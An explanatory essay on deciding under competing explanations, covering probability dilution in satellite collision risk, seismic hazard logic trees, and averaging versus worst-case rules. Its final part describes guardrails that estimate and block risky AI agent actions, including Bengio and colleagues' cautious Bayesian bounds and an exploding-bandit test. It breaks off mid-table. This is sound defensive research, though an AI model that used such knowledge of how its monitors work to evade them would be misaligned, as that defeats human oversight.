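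Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) argue in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* that psychology researchers often use a default prior because it is convenient, not because they believe it. A 90% interval is guaranteed to contain the truth 90% of the time in the long run only if the prior matches how the true values arise. Trying other priors may not resolve the problem, because researchers can almost always find one that overturns the conclusion. Liu and colleagues propose adjusting the intervals until they contain the truth at least as often as stated, whatever the true value is. In their simulations, unadjusted intervals sometimes fell short of the stated rate, while adjusted ones consistently met it. The adjustment still assumes that the model of the data is correct, so it does not protect against a missing explanation.

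### Probability dilution

Satellite operators have encountered a strange effect of a default prior. When two objects will pass close to each other, an operator estimates their positions from tracking data, calculates the probability of a collision, and decides whether to move. With a flat prior, the calculation treats the true separation as following a bell curve around the estimated separation. The probability of a collision is the share of this distribution within the objects' combined radius.

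For example, suppose the combined radius is 5 metres and the estimated miss distance is 25 metres. The uncertainty in the table is the standard deviation of the estimate in each of the two relevant directions.

| Tracking uncertainty | Calculated probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| 8 metres | 0.2% |
| 17.5 metres | 1.5% |
| 100 metres | 0.12% |
| 800 metres | 0.002% |

At first, poorer tracking raises the probability of a collision, because a collision becomes compatible with the data. Beyond a certain point, it lowers the probability, because the distribution spreads over such a large area that little of it falls on the small disc where the objects would collide. When the uncertainty S is high, the probability is roughly R²/(2S²), where R is the objects' combined radius, so doubling S divides the probability by four.

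Engineers call this probability dilution. Ryan Martin's *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) describes it as paradoxical, because the calculation makes the satellite look safer when the data become less informative. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that if the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, the operator will always calculate at least a 99.5% chance of safety, even when the best estimate is a direct hit. Ratios above ten are normal, since satellites are metres across and the uncertainty is usually hundreds of metres.

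Lowering the alarm threshold helps only up to a point. Balch and colleagues examined a threshold used by a NASA team, which treated a collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. When the uncertainty is ten times the objects' combined radius, this threshold would catch about 91% of impending head-on collisions. At 20 times the radius it would catch 65%, and above about 34 times it would catch none, because no possible data could produce a probability that high. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, that limit is about 170 metres.

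### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to probability theory itself. Probabilities must add up to one, so any probability an operator does not assign to "collision" goes to "no collision", even when the data support neither. Balch and colleagues also prove that something similar can happen with almost any continuous distribution over an unknown quantity. For any true value θ, any small α and any probability p below one, some set A excludes θ but receives a probability of at least 1 − α in at least a proportion p of possible datasets.

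The short proof uses an interval around the true value that is so narrow that the distribution almost never gives it a probability above α. A is the claim that the value lies outside this interval. For example, if a reactor's true threshold is 212.37°C, A might be the claim that the threshold is not within a millionth of a degree of that figure. This claim is false, but practically every analysis will give it a probability near 1.

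A Bayesian can reply that the theorem is harmless, because picking out the false claim requires knowing the true value. The same claim about an interval chosen blindly would nearly always be true, and giving it a high probability would be correct. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether the affected claims matter in practice. They argue that the claims do matter for collisions, because the disc that represents a collision is small and analysts know where it is before the data arrive.

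Bayesians have a stronger reply about the satellites. Imagine a million encounters in which the true separations are spread evenly over a square kilometre. A disc with a radius of 5 metres covers about 79 square metres, so about 79 of the encounters will be collisions. If the prior matches this spread, the calculated probabilities will also average about 79 in a million, however good or bad the tracking is. Precise tracking gives a few encounters a high probability and the rest almost none. Poor tracking gives many encounters a similar small probability, which makes the collisions harder to identify in advance but doesn't lower their expected number.

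On this view, both sides are right about different quantities. Of the encounters with a calculated risk of 0.5%, one in 200 will end in a collision. With poor tracking, it is also true that every collision will have been given a calculated risk of 0.5% or less. The operator's mistake is to treat a low probability as evidence that the tracking has established safety. Balch and colleagues nearly concede the first point in a footnote, saying that if the prior is based on real frequencies, the result may be interpretable as a real frequency too. But the reply depends on that prior, and operators who use a flat prior for convenience have not shown that it matches the traffic in orbit.

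Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, attribute the problem to combining a vague prior with a quantity such as distance. A prior that is flat over positions on a plane is far from flat over distances, since a ring at 100 metres has ten times the area of an equally thin ring at 10 metres. The prior therefore makes a wide miss more probable than a narrow one before any data arrive.

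Cunen and colleagues propose an alternative based on how often the data would mislead. In one example, the objects' combined radius is 2, the uncertainty is 2.5 and the estimated distance is 5, all in the same units. The Bayesian probability of a collision is about 5%. Their method gives a collision a "confidence" of 22%, which is the chance that objects passing at a distance of exactly 2 would produce an estimate of 5 or more. In simulations where the true distance was 1.99, just short enough for a collision, the Bayesian probability of a miss rose as the noise increased, while their method gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only about 5% of cases. However, the 22% is not a probability of collision, so an operator cannot multiply it by the cost of losing a satellite to get an expected loss.

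Cunen and colleagues also note that experienced analysts know about dilution and use a high calculated probability to identify dangerous encounters, but do not take a low one as a guarantee of safety.

Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region around the estimate that would contain the true separation in, say, 95% of cases, and moving the satellite whenever that region touches the collision disc. This limits the share of impending collisions that the operator misses to 5%, however poor the tracking, but it leads to many unnecessary manoeuvres. With a combined radius of 5 metres and an uncertainty of 100 metres, the operator would move whenever the estimated miss was less than about 250 metres. If true separations are spread evenly, the operator would make about 2,500 manoeuvres for every impending collision. Reducing the uncertainty to 10 metres would cut that number to about 35.

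## Choosing between the average, a percentile and the worst case

People can agree on the explanations and their weights and still disagree about what to do. Engineers who design nuclear plants to withstand earthquakes have argued about this for decades. Some design for the average of the explanations' predictions. Others prefer a high percentile, which is exceeded only by predictions with a small share of the total weight, or the prediction of the worst explanation they consider plausible.

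### From a logic tree to many hazard curves

A plant's designers need to know how hard the ground might shake once in 10,000 years, but records of strong earthquakes often cover only a few centuries. In *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Zanetti (2023) points out that fully validating a hazard model would take thousands of years of data.

Small earthquakes are common enough to count, but counting them isn't enough to tell how often large ones happen. The Gutenberg–Richter law, a standard formula, gives the number of earthquakes of magnitude m in an area as 10^(a − bm), where a and b are constants for that area. Suppose two seismologists agree on the number of magnitude 3 earthquakes, but one puts b at 0.9 and the other at 1.1. The first expects one magnitude 7 earthquake for about every 4,000 of magnitude 3, and the second expects one for about every 25,000. The formula may not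 hold close to a fault, and some seismologists use models of the fault instead.

Since the 1980s, analysts have set out such choices in a logic tree. The first fork might separate the Gutenberg–Richter law from a fault model, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Later forks separate different values of b, or different models of how shaking fades with distance. Analysts assign each weight as if the earlier choices on the path were correct, so a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. A path with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.09.

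Each complete path through the tree is one explanation and produces a hazard curve, which gives the yearly frequency of shaking above each level at the site. A tree with a few forks can produce dozens of curves. At each level, averaging the frequencies using the paths' weights gives the mean hazard curve, and ranking them gives the percentiles.

The weights usually come from a panel of experts. In 1997 a US committee on seismic hazard set out a procedure in which the experts have to agree that the combined distribution represents their group, or the wider scientific community, but don't have to agree on a model.

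The committee was responding to two large American studies of nuclear sites. According to *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026), the engineer Allin Cornell found in 1992 that the two studies had broadly similar median curves for a given site, but that one study's curves were more spread out, which made its mean hazard significantly higher.

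### The dispute over the mean

Suppose that five explanations disagree about how often shaking at a site will exceed the level a plant can withstand. (The numbers are invented.)

| Explanation | Weight | Times the limit is exceeded per million years | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 20 | 6 |
| 3 | 25% | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 16% | 80 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 4% | 3,000 | 120 |
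| Mean | | | 151.3 |

The fifth explanation has 4% of the weight but supplies 79% of the mean. The median is 20, and the 84th and 95th percentiles are both 80. If the regulator accepts no more than 100 per million years, or 1 in 10,000 a year, the plant fails on the mean and passes on all three percentiles.

In 2005 Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued that designers should choose a percentile according to how confident they want to be, partly because the mean is very sensitive to extreme branches. McGuire, Cornell and Toro defended the mean that same year in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*. They argued that the mean is "always preferable" to a percentile for decisions that need a single figure, and that it fits with existing safety goals and cost-benefit analysis.

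The argument for the mean is clearest with many sites. If 1,000 sites have the same evidence and each explanation is true at a share of sites equal to its weight, shaking will exceed the limit about 15 times in a century, as the mean predicts. The 84th percentile would predict 8 and the median 2.

The British seismologist Roger Musson also answered Abrahamson and Bommer in 2005, in *Against Fractiles*. Percentiles depend on how much detail a model contains, which is a serious problem. Suppose one model treats large earthquakes as equally likely anywhere in a region and puts the frequency at 100 per million years. A more detailed model has a single fault in an unknown location. There is a 10% chance that the fault lies near the site, where it would produce a frequency of 1,000, and otherwise the frequency is zero. Both models describe the same ignorance and both have a mean of 100. But the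 84th and 95th percentiles are both 100 in the first model, while in the second they are zero and 1,000.

The mean is still too sensitive to one branch, because experts often describe a model only as "unlikely" and leave someone else to choose the number. If that person gives the fifth explanation 1% instead of 4%, the mean falls to 62 and the plant passes. At 10%, the mean is 329. Zanetti calls turning words into weights partly arbitrary and notes that it can make the estimated hazard too high or too low.

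A good response is to test the extreme branch. Suppose that 300 years of local records show no shaking above the plant's limit. Such a record had a probability of about 41% under the fifth explanation and at least 97% under each of the others. Bayes' rule cuts the fifth explanation's weight to 1.7%, and the mean falls to about 82, below the regulator's limit. This update is legitimate only if the experts had not already used the same records to set the weights. Deleting the branch would have cut the mean to about 33 without any evidence. Jon Ake of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a co-author warn that failing to capture the uncertainty in the inputs may bias the mean.

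Critics have also questioned whether the weights are probabilities. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008), doubted that the branches of logic trees used in practice are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Musson, in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment* (2012), replied that this is an obstacle only if each branch represents its model as "true". Weights are also commonly read as degrees of belief that a model is the one to use. This reading avoids the problem, but the guarantees for averaging that require a true explanation on the list then no longer apply.

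As a compromise, Bommer and Scherbaum suggested averaging the levels of shaking instead of the frequencies. Suppose the plant's limit is 0.3 g (30% of the acceleration of gravity) and that doubling the level of shaking makes it four times rarer under every explanation. The 1-in-10,000-year shaking is then 0.37 g on the mean hazard curve, but 0.22 g if we calculate it under each of the five explanations and average the results. The fifth explanation contributes about 30% of the 0.22 g, compared with 79% of the mean frequency.

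Real trees are seldom as lopsided as the one in the table. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared thirty site studies, nearly all for nuclear facilities. The level of shaking from the mean curve was usually between 1.0 and 1.5 times the level from the median curve, and most studies were near 1.2. A few had ratios two or three times as high, as the invented site does at 2.7. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas found the ratio a poor measure of overall uncertainty because outlying branches affect it strongly. Such branches can also distort averages in the 2023 US national earthquake model, and OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps* include a map of the mean's percentile at each location.

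### What nuclear regulators use

Most regulators and engineers use the mean. Zanetti quotes a recent textbook that calls it the "nearly universal choice" for summarising results, though Aldama-Bustos and Douglas also mention designs based on the 84th percentile.

In the United States, an older NRC guide took its reference probability from the median hazard at 29 sites. The NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007) uses the mean instead. For sites in the central and eastern states, analysts weight credible alternative models of earthquake sources in a logic tree. The design must allow for at least the level of shaking that, according to the mean hazard curve, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year. The target is a mean annual probability of 1 in 100,000 that shaking will start to deform important structures significantly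 and permanently.

British designers also use a threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year for natural hazards. According to a report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, attempts to describe rarer events gave results that could distort the picture of risk and unbalance a plant's design.

Regulators still use percentiles. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a major revision of its licensing rules. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), an accompanying draft guide sorts the events that could start an accident by the upper 95% confidence bound on their frequency. Events at or above 1 in 10,000 a year need a conservative safety analysis. Those between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million need a more realistic analysis, and rarer events mostly need none.

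A 95% bound is usually stricter than the mean, but an explanation with less than 5% of the weight can raise the mean above the bound. If the table described an event of this kind, its bound would be 80 per million years, so the event would be excluded from the conservative analysis even though its mean of 151 is above the threshold.

Percentiles give companies a reason to collect data. Engineers at Bechtel found that measuring a site more thoroughly could lower the 84th-percentile shaking, because better data narrow the spread. They note that the guidelines specify the mean, so a company that pays for the measurements may benefit little.

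### Averaging dose-response curves

Food-safety regulators have a similar problem when they use animal tests to set limits on a chemical. For many years they started from the highest tested dose that caused no detectable harm. This dose has to be one of the few the experimenters chose. It also tends to be higher in small studies because they can miss harm that a larger study would detect, so weak evidence could lead to a more permissive limit.

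The European Food Safety Authority prefers the benchmark dose, which is the dose that causes a small, specified effect. Assessors estimate it by fitting a curve to the results, but several curves usually fit. Under the authority's 2009 guidance, they calculated a lower bound on the benchmark dose from each acceptable curve and used the lowest, which is a worst-case rule. In 2017, the authority recommended averaging over the curves instead, and its 2022 guidance recommends doing so with Bayesian methods.

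Assessors now fit a standard set of curves and combine their distributions for the benchmark dose, using the curves' posterior weights. The 5th percentile of the combined distribution is the usual starting point for setting a safe limit. The ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Suppose that three curves fit a study. Each gives a bell-shaped distribution for the benchmark dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. (These figures are illustrative.)

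| Curve | Weight | Mean | Standard deviation | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20 | 3 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 30% | 14 | 2 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 10% | 6 | 1 | 4.4 |

The 2009 rule gives 4.4 as long as the third curve remains acceptable, however improbable that curve is. The new method averages over the explanations and then adds caution by taking the 5th percentile of the combined distribution. This gives 6.0, because half of the third curve's 10% lies below that dose. But if the third curve's weight fell to 4% and the second's rose to 36%, the limit would jump to 10.1. The third curve would no longer fill the lowest 5% of the distribution, so making it predict harm at still lower doses would hardly change the limit.

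### Five rules for the same plant

Suppose shaking above the nuclear plant's limit would cost $10 billion, and stronger supports would cut the frequency of such shaking by 90% under every explanation. The most a manager should pay for the supports each year depends on the decision rule.

| Rule | Frequency used, per million years | Most to pay each year |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest explanation | 20 | $180,000 |
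| 84th percentile | 80 | $720,000 |
| Average | 151 | $1.36 million |
| Average with extra weight on bad explanations | 288 | $2.59 million |
| Worst plausible explanation | 3,000 | $27 million |

If the weights are right, choosing the option with the lowest expected loss under the average costs the least over many such decisions. A company that spends $27 million a year on supports worth $1.36 million a year has less to spend on other protection, such as flood barriers. The rule's weakness is that it depends on the weights. The supports are worth about $560,000 a year if the fifth explanation has a weight of 1%, and almost $3 million a year if it has a weight of 10%.

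A percentile protects the decision from a badly chosen weight on one extreme explanation, and it is easy to explain to the public. But it doesn't reflect how bad outcomes are beyond the chosen point. If the fifth explanation had predicted 30,000 instead of 3,000, the 84th percentile would still have been 80.

### Planning for the worst plausible explanation

The worst-case rule requires a list of plausible explanations but no weights. It suits someone who cannot defend any set of weights and could not survive the worst loss. *A Sampling-Based Computational Strategy for the Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2006) describes why assigning weights can assume more than is known. If an engineer knows only that a quantity lies between two limits, treating every value between them as equally likely assumes a 50% chance that it lies in the lower half, which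 the engineer does not know.

Economists usually trace the modern form of the worst-case rule to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. In 1989 they described a decision-maker who considers a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its worst expected result across those distributions. Bengio proposes that an AI system should refuse an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm. This is similar but stricter, because it rejects options without comparing them.

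A rule of that stricter kind can forbid every option, including doing nothing. It would forbid closing the nuclear plant as well as running it if a plausible explanation of the power system predicted that closure would cause deadly blackouts in a cold winter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's version always permits at least one option, because it selects the one whose worst result is least bad. It can still lead to strange choices. Suppose one option costs $100 million under the worst explanation and nothing under the others, while another costs $99 million under all of them. The rule favors the second, even if the worst explanation is very unlikely.

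The decision depends heavily on which explanations count as plausible. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) points out that a worst-case rule does not by itself determine how the set of plausible explanations should change as evidence arrives. Under such a rule, the manager would still pay $27 million after 300 quiet years, but only $720,000 as soon as somebody removed the fifth explanation from the set.

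Zanetti prefers to enlarge the set as the stakes rise. Experts give a narrow range of estimates in which they have some confidence, and wider ranges in which they have more. In one version, a manager might consider only the first three explanations for a minor decision and plan for 40 per million years, but would consider all five when deciding whether to close the plant. This makes the choice of set explicit, but someone still has to decide how much confidence each decision requires.

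Evidence can also make the worst case worse, an effect called dilation that Grünwald (2016) discusses in *Safe Probability*. Suppose an engineer knows that 90% of a plant's pipe joints will hold and notices that some have a blue mark, but has not counted the marks and does not know what they mean. The 10% that will fail could be the marked joints or the unmarked ones. Before checking a particular joint for a mark, the engineer gives it a 90% chance of holding. Afterwards, the worst plausible chance is zero whether or not the joint has a mark, so an engineer who follows the worst-case rule would do better not to check.

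### Giving bad explanations extra weight

Many people would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, even if they don't care which color they bet on. Averaging over the possible mixtures gives both bets a 50% chance of winning. Daniel Ellsberg discussed such preferences in 1961, and economists call the dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. It leads to decision rules that lie between using the average and using the worst case.

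Under the fourth rule in the table, the manager may reassign weight to make the forecast as bad as possible, but no explanation may end up with more than twice its original weight. The fifth explanation rises from 4% to 8%, the fourth from 16% to 32% and the third from 25% to 50%. The second gets the remaining 10%, and the forecast is 288 per million years. If the limit were the original weight, the forecast would be the ordinary average, and if it were 25 times the original weight, the fifth explanation could take all the weight and the forecast would be the worst case.

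This is a simple case of a construction by Van Oosten and Wang, which separates a person's beliefs about the explanations from their attitude to disagreement among those explanations. Evidence changes the beliefs by Bayes' rule. In a quiet century, for example, the fifth explanation loses weight, so the cautious forecast falls. Van Oosten and Wang show that, under certain technical conditions, the adjusted forecast approaches a single explanation's forecast as the weight concentrates on that explanation. This is an advantage over a worst-case rule with a fixed list of explanations.

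The smooth ambiguity model, an older method that Klibanoff and colleagues published in 2005, calculates the expected loss under each explanation, gives large losses more than proportional weight, and then averages. If the weighting is done by squaring, the plant's five frequencies combine to about 601 per million years, which is the square root of the average squared frequency.

Van Oosten and Wang show that averaging can go wrong when the measure of risk is not an expected loss. Banks use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. Suppose that one explanation predicts no loss and an equally likely one predicts a 10% chance of losing $100 million. Their shortfalls are zero and $100 million, which average $50 million. But averaging the predictions first gives a 5% chance of the loss, and so a shortfall of $100 million. If both explanations had predicted a 5%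 chance, either method would have given $100 million. Averaging the shortfalls is therefore incautious, because it makes the bank look safer when the explanations disagree. Van Oosten and Wang avoid this by averaging the predictions under a set of altered weights, calculating the shortfall of each average, and using the largest.

The weakness of all these methods is that the evidence does not determine how much extra weight to add. The plant's figure would be 664 with a fivefold limit instead of a twofold one, and 1,248 with a tenfold limit. Two regulators with the same data and weights could defend any of these figures, and no observation would show which regulator was right.

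Giving the listed explanations extra weight also offers no protection if the truth is missing from the list. Van Oosten and Wang handle misspecification with a separate adjustment based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One common form of this adjustment considers every forecast within a chosen divergence of the average and uses the worst. With a limit of 0.001 for each year of observation, the plant's frequency rises from 151 to about 980 per million years. Such a small limit allows this large an increase because records distinguish poorly between the two forecasts. If 980 were the true frequency, a thousand years of records would typically shift the odds between them by a factor of only about 2.7. The limit therefore describes how large an error could have gone unnoticed in the records, but not which errors are plausible.

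### Working with one explanation

A good reason to stick with one explanation, at least for a time, is that people can check its claims. If the fifth explanation is true, the site has had about nine shocks above the plant's limit in the past 3,000 years, and geologists can look for toppled rocks and disturbed layers of sand. The average implies about half a shock, which none of the explanations predicts. If the geologists find nothing, they have reason to doubt the fifth explanation, whereas someone who averages only has to adjust the weights. Critics can also challenge one model's assumptions more easily than those of a mixture of dozens.

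A single explanation also gives a coherent plan. Suppose pressure is rising in a tank, and one explanation calls for shutting a valve while another calls for opening it. Leaving the valve half open as a compromise may give the tank a lower average chance of surviving than either plan.

| Plan | Chance the tank survives under the first explanation | Under the second | Average with weights of 60% and 40% |
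|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the valve | 99% | 20% | 67% |
| Open the valve | 10% | 95% | 44% |
| Leave it half open | 30% | 40% | 34% |

The table can also be used to answer this objection. The operator works out how each complete plan would do under each explanation, averages those results rather than the plans themselves, and shuts the valve. Someone who believed the first explanation would also shut it, but the operator has reason to keep a hand on the valve and watch for signs of the second.

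In the same way, a geologist can spend years developing the fifth explanation while the plant's designers give it 4%. The US committee's procedure for expert panels separates these roles. Scientists first act as proponents, responsible for their own models, and may later evaluate other people's. A separate integrator is responsible for the weights and the final result. This separation matters because explaining how a hypothesis could be true tends to raise people's confidence in it, as Koehler found in his review.

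The NRC's method also goes from the average back to particular cases. After calculating the mean hazard, analysts identify the magnitudes and distances that contribute most to it, and use those earthquakes to study how the soil at the site would respond. They do this separately for fast and slow shaking. Otherwise they might combine a small nearby earthquake with a large distant one and design for a medium earthquake at a medium distance, which no fault in the area could produce.

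Grünwald suggests when it is safe to predict from one convenient distribution. The engineer with the marked pipe joints can ignore the marks and use 90% for every joint. Over many joints, the results will on average be as good as the engineer expects, whatever the marks mean, provided that a failure does as much harm at a marked joint as at an unmarked one. If the marked joints carry poison and the others carry water, the 90% figure is no longer safe. Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to list the predictions for which it is reliable. At the chemical plant, the list for the stable explanation would include another run at the usual temperature but not the hotter one.

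## Estimating the risk of an AI system's actions

AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands on a company's computers. A new kind of action is a little like the hotter run at the chemical plant. As a precaution, a separate system called a guardrail can estimate the risk of each proposed action and block the action if the estimate is too high. A guardrail that relies on one explanation of its data may be overconfident. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors have done much of the work on avoiding this. Some of their guardrails average over explanations, and others use the highest risk that any plausible explanation predicts as a cautious bound.

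### Why ordinary training allows a single explanation

Developers usually train a neural network by adjusting it until it gives the training data a high probability. Bengio and colleagues warn in their Scientist AI proposal that this training does not push the network to spread probability across explanations that fit the data equally well.

Suppose three networks have learned from the forty quiet runs of the reactor. The first predicts as if the stable explanation were true, the second as if the threshold explanation were true, and the third averages the two. All three give each quiet run a probability of 99.9%, so they have the same total logarithmic score, about −0.04. But for the hotter run, they put the risk at 0.1%, 50% and 25%, respectively. The developers can't use the score to choose among the three, and which one they get may depend on the random numbers at the start of training.

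More varied data would change this. Suppose the data came from thousands of plants, that half of them had a threshold, and that many had already tried a hotter run. A network that could not tell the two kinds of plant apart would get its best score by predicting 25%. Müller and colleagues used this effect when they trained a network on datasets simulated from many explanations. The problem is therefore worst where the training data contain few known outcomes, as with harms that AI systems have not yet caused.

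Reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error to earn a high reward, has a similar weakness. If several strategies earn equally high rewards, the network may settle on any one of them. Bengio and colleagues prefer methods that keep all the good strategies, and they propose doing the same with explanations.

### Sampling explanations in proportion to their weight

Scientist AI would have two parts. One would generate causal explanations of the data, and the other would answer questions by averaging over those explanations. Nobody could list all the possible explanations, so a network would learn to sample them in proportion to their posterior probability.

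GFlowNets (generative flow networks) are one method for training such a network. The network builds an explanation piece by piece, for example by adding one arrow at a time to a causal graph. Training aims to make the probability of producing each finished explanation proportional to a score, here the prior times the likelihood. After the chemist's test at the plant, the scores were 0.45 for the stable explanation and 0.15 for the threshold explanation, so the network should produce the stable one 75% of the time.

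In simplified form, training can check the network's probabilities without adding up the scores of every explanation. If the probabilities are right, dividing each explanation's probability by its score always gives the same number. Here, 0.75 ÷ 0.45 and 0.25 ÷ 0.15 are both about 1.67. If the network always produced the stable explanation, the ratios would be about 2.2 and 0, and training would penalise the difference, which ordinary training does not do.

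The second part learns from outcomes simulated with the sampled explanations, as Müller and colleagues' network did. Only computing power limits the supply of simulated data, so Bengio and colleagues expect the answers to approach the exact average as computing power grows. For the short term, they suggest adapting existing language models to give short explanations along with their estimates of risk.

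There is little evidence that this works at scale. Researchers have used a similar objective to fine-tune language models to sample chains of reasoning. But when Bengio and colleagues wrote their proposal, researchers had sampled causal explanations only in specialised domains, where the descriptions were short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models. Training several copies of one network is easier, but they may all make the same mistakes, as the 50 medical classifiers sometimes did.

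### Ambiguous instructions

A guardrail also has to interpret instructions, and an instruction with several plausible meanings can be treated like data with several plausible explanations. Suppose that a company tells an agent to clear out old customer records, but never to delete anything a customer still needs. The agent proposes to delete the records of all closed accounts. If "needs" refers to using the service, the deletion has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule. If it also covers tax returns and legal disputes, the chance is 60%. (These figures are invented.)

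The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe generates plausible interpretations of the safety rule, estimates the probability that the action breaks the rule, and rejects the action if that probability is above a limit. If the narrow interpretation has a weight of 90% and the broad one 10%, the average probability of a violation is about 6%, and a guardrail with a 10% limit allows the deletion.

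They also describe a stricter version, which estimates the chance that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation. In this example that chance is at least 60%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. This version uses the weight of the broad interpretation only to decide whether that interpretation is plausible.

An ambiguous instruction is often easier to resolve than doubt about a reactor, because the agent can ask the person who gave the instruction. Bengio and colleagues would let the guardrail refer doubtful cases to people. Asking may not settle a disputed moral term, though, and they accept in their 2026 paper that their system is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth.

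### A committee with one correct member

A guardrail that calculated the average perfectly could still allow a very dangerous action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with their committee, in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Suppose all ten members' theories fit the data equally well, but nine put the risk of an action at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is about 6%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action, even though the real risk is 60% if the tenth member is correct.

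If each member is equally likely to be correct, the average is calibrated over many such committees, but it doesn't limit how high the risk of this particular action could be. The highest estimate does. If some member has the correct theory, the real risk is at most 60%. But relying on the highest estimate lets a single eccentric member block any action, so Bengio and colleagues take account of how plausible each theory is.

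Their first bound multiplies each explanation's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts. The guardrail finds the explanation with the largest product and uses that explanation's probability of harm as its estimate. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, this estimate will be at least as high as the true probability. They assume that

- the list of explanations is finite or countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on
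- the true explanation is on the list and has a prior above zero
- no two explanations give the same probabilities to every possible observation
- the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution
- the observations and explanations meet some technical conditions, which ordinary discrete data and data with probability densities satisfy.

The proof compares the true explanation, which has weight w and probability of harm p, with the selected one, which has weight w′ and probability of harm p′. Under these assumptions, the true explanation eventually has the largest weight, so w ≥ w′ and therefore wp′ ≥ w′p′. The selected explanation has the largest product, so w′p′ ≥ wp. Together these give wp′ ≥ wp, and dividing by w gives p′ ≥ p.

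The theorem's guarantee holds only once the guardrail has enough data, and before then the guardrail can underestimate the risk. Suppose the true explanation has a weight of 10% and predicts a 50% risk, while a rival has a weight of 90% and predicts a 10% risk. Multiplying weight by risk gives 5% for the true explanation and 9% for the rival, so the guardrail selects the rival and estimates the risk at 10%, a fifth of the true figure. More data would correct this, but the theorem provides no way to tell whether the guardrail has enough.

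The third assumption rules out the reactor case altogether, because the stable and threshold explanations make the same predictions about the quiet runs.

### When observations depend on one another

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. Bengio and colleagues prove a second bound that doesn't require the data to be independent or the explanations to all differ. It still requires a countable list of explanations in which the true one has a positive prior probability, and its technical conditions are slightly stronger.

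Without independence, the weight of the true explanation may never approach 100%, but it is unlikely to fall very far. For any small probability δ, the weight has at least a 1 − δ chance of never dropping below δ times its prior. With a prior of 50% and δ = 5%, it has at least a 95% chance of never dropping below 2.5%.

The reason is that one divided by the true explanation's weight never rises on average. Suppose a coin is fair, the true explanation and a rival start with equal weights, and the rival gives heads a probability of 90%. One divided by the true explanation's weight starts at 2. A head cuts the weight to about 36% and raises this number to 2.8, while a tail lifts the weight to about 83% and lowers the number to 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the number's expected value after the flip is still 2. Bengio and colleagues compare the number to a share price that nobody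 can expect to rise. The chance that such a price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise, an investor could make an expected profit by buying at the start and selling at that point.

To use this result, the guardrail ranks the explanations by weight and sets a number α between 0 and 1. It keeps an explanation if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that explanation and all those above it. Suppose four explanations have weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and α is 5%. The guardrail keeps the third because 8% is more than 5% of 98%, but drops the fourth because 2% is less than 5% of 100%. The cautious bound is the highest probability of harm under any of the remaining explanations.

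If α is smaller than δ times the true explanation's prior, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the true explanation stays on the shortlist at every step. If it does stay, the bound is at least as high as the true risk of every action the guardrail considers. For the reactor with equal priors and δ = 5%, α must be below 2.5%. Both explanations stay on the shortlist, and the bound for the hotter run is 50%.

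A simpler version of the theorem doesn't use a shortlist. Its upper bound on the probability of harm is the largest product of an explanation's weight and harm probability, divided by δ times the true explanation's prior. For the hotter run, the bound is 0.25 ÷ 0.025 = 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten features that were on or off at random. The agent could see the features but not the list of ten random yes-or-no values that determined which features counted. An arm's mean reward was the number of its features that were both on and counted, and each pull added random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

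Bengio and colleagues made the bandit explode, ending the episode, whenever the reward from a pull exceeded a limit. They wanted to imitate situations in which what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The limit was about 4.1, which is the best arm's mean reward averaged over many random bandits. The chance that a pull causes an explosion is therefore about 2% for an arm with a mean reward of 2, 13% for a mean of 3, and 45% for a mean of 4.

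The agent gave all 1,024 possible hidden lists equal priors, updated their weights after each pull, and tended to choose arms with a high expected reward. An episode lasted at most 25 pulls and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, using several limits on the risk of each pull.

| What the guardrail compared with the limit | Deaths and reward |
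|---|---|
| True risk, using the hidden list | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
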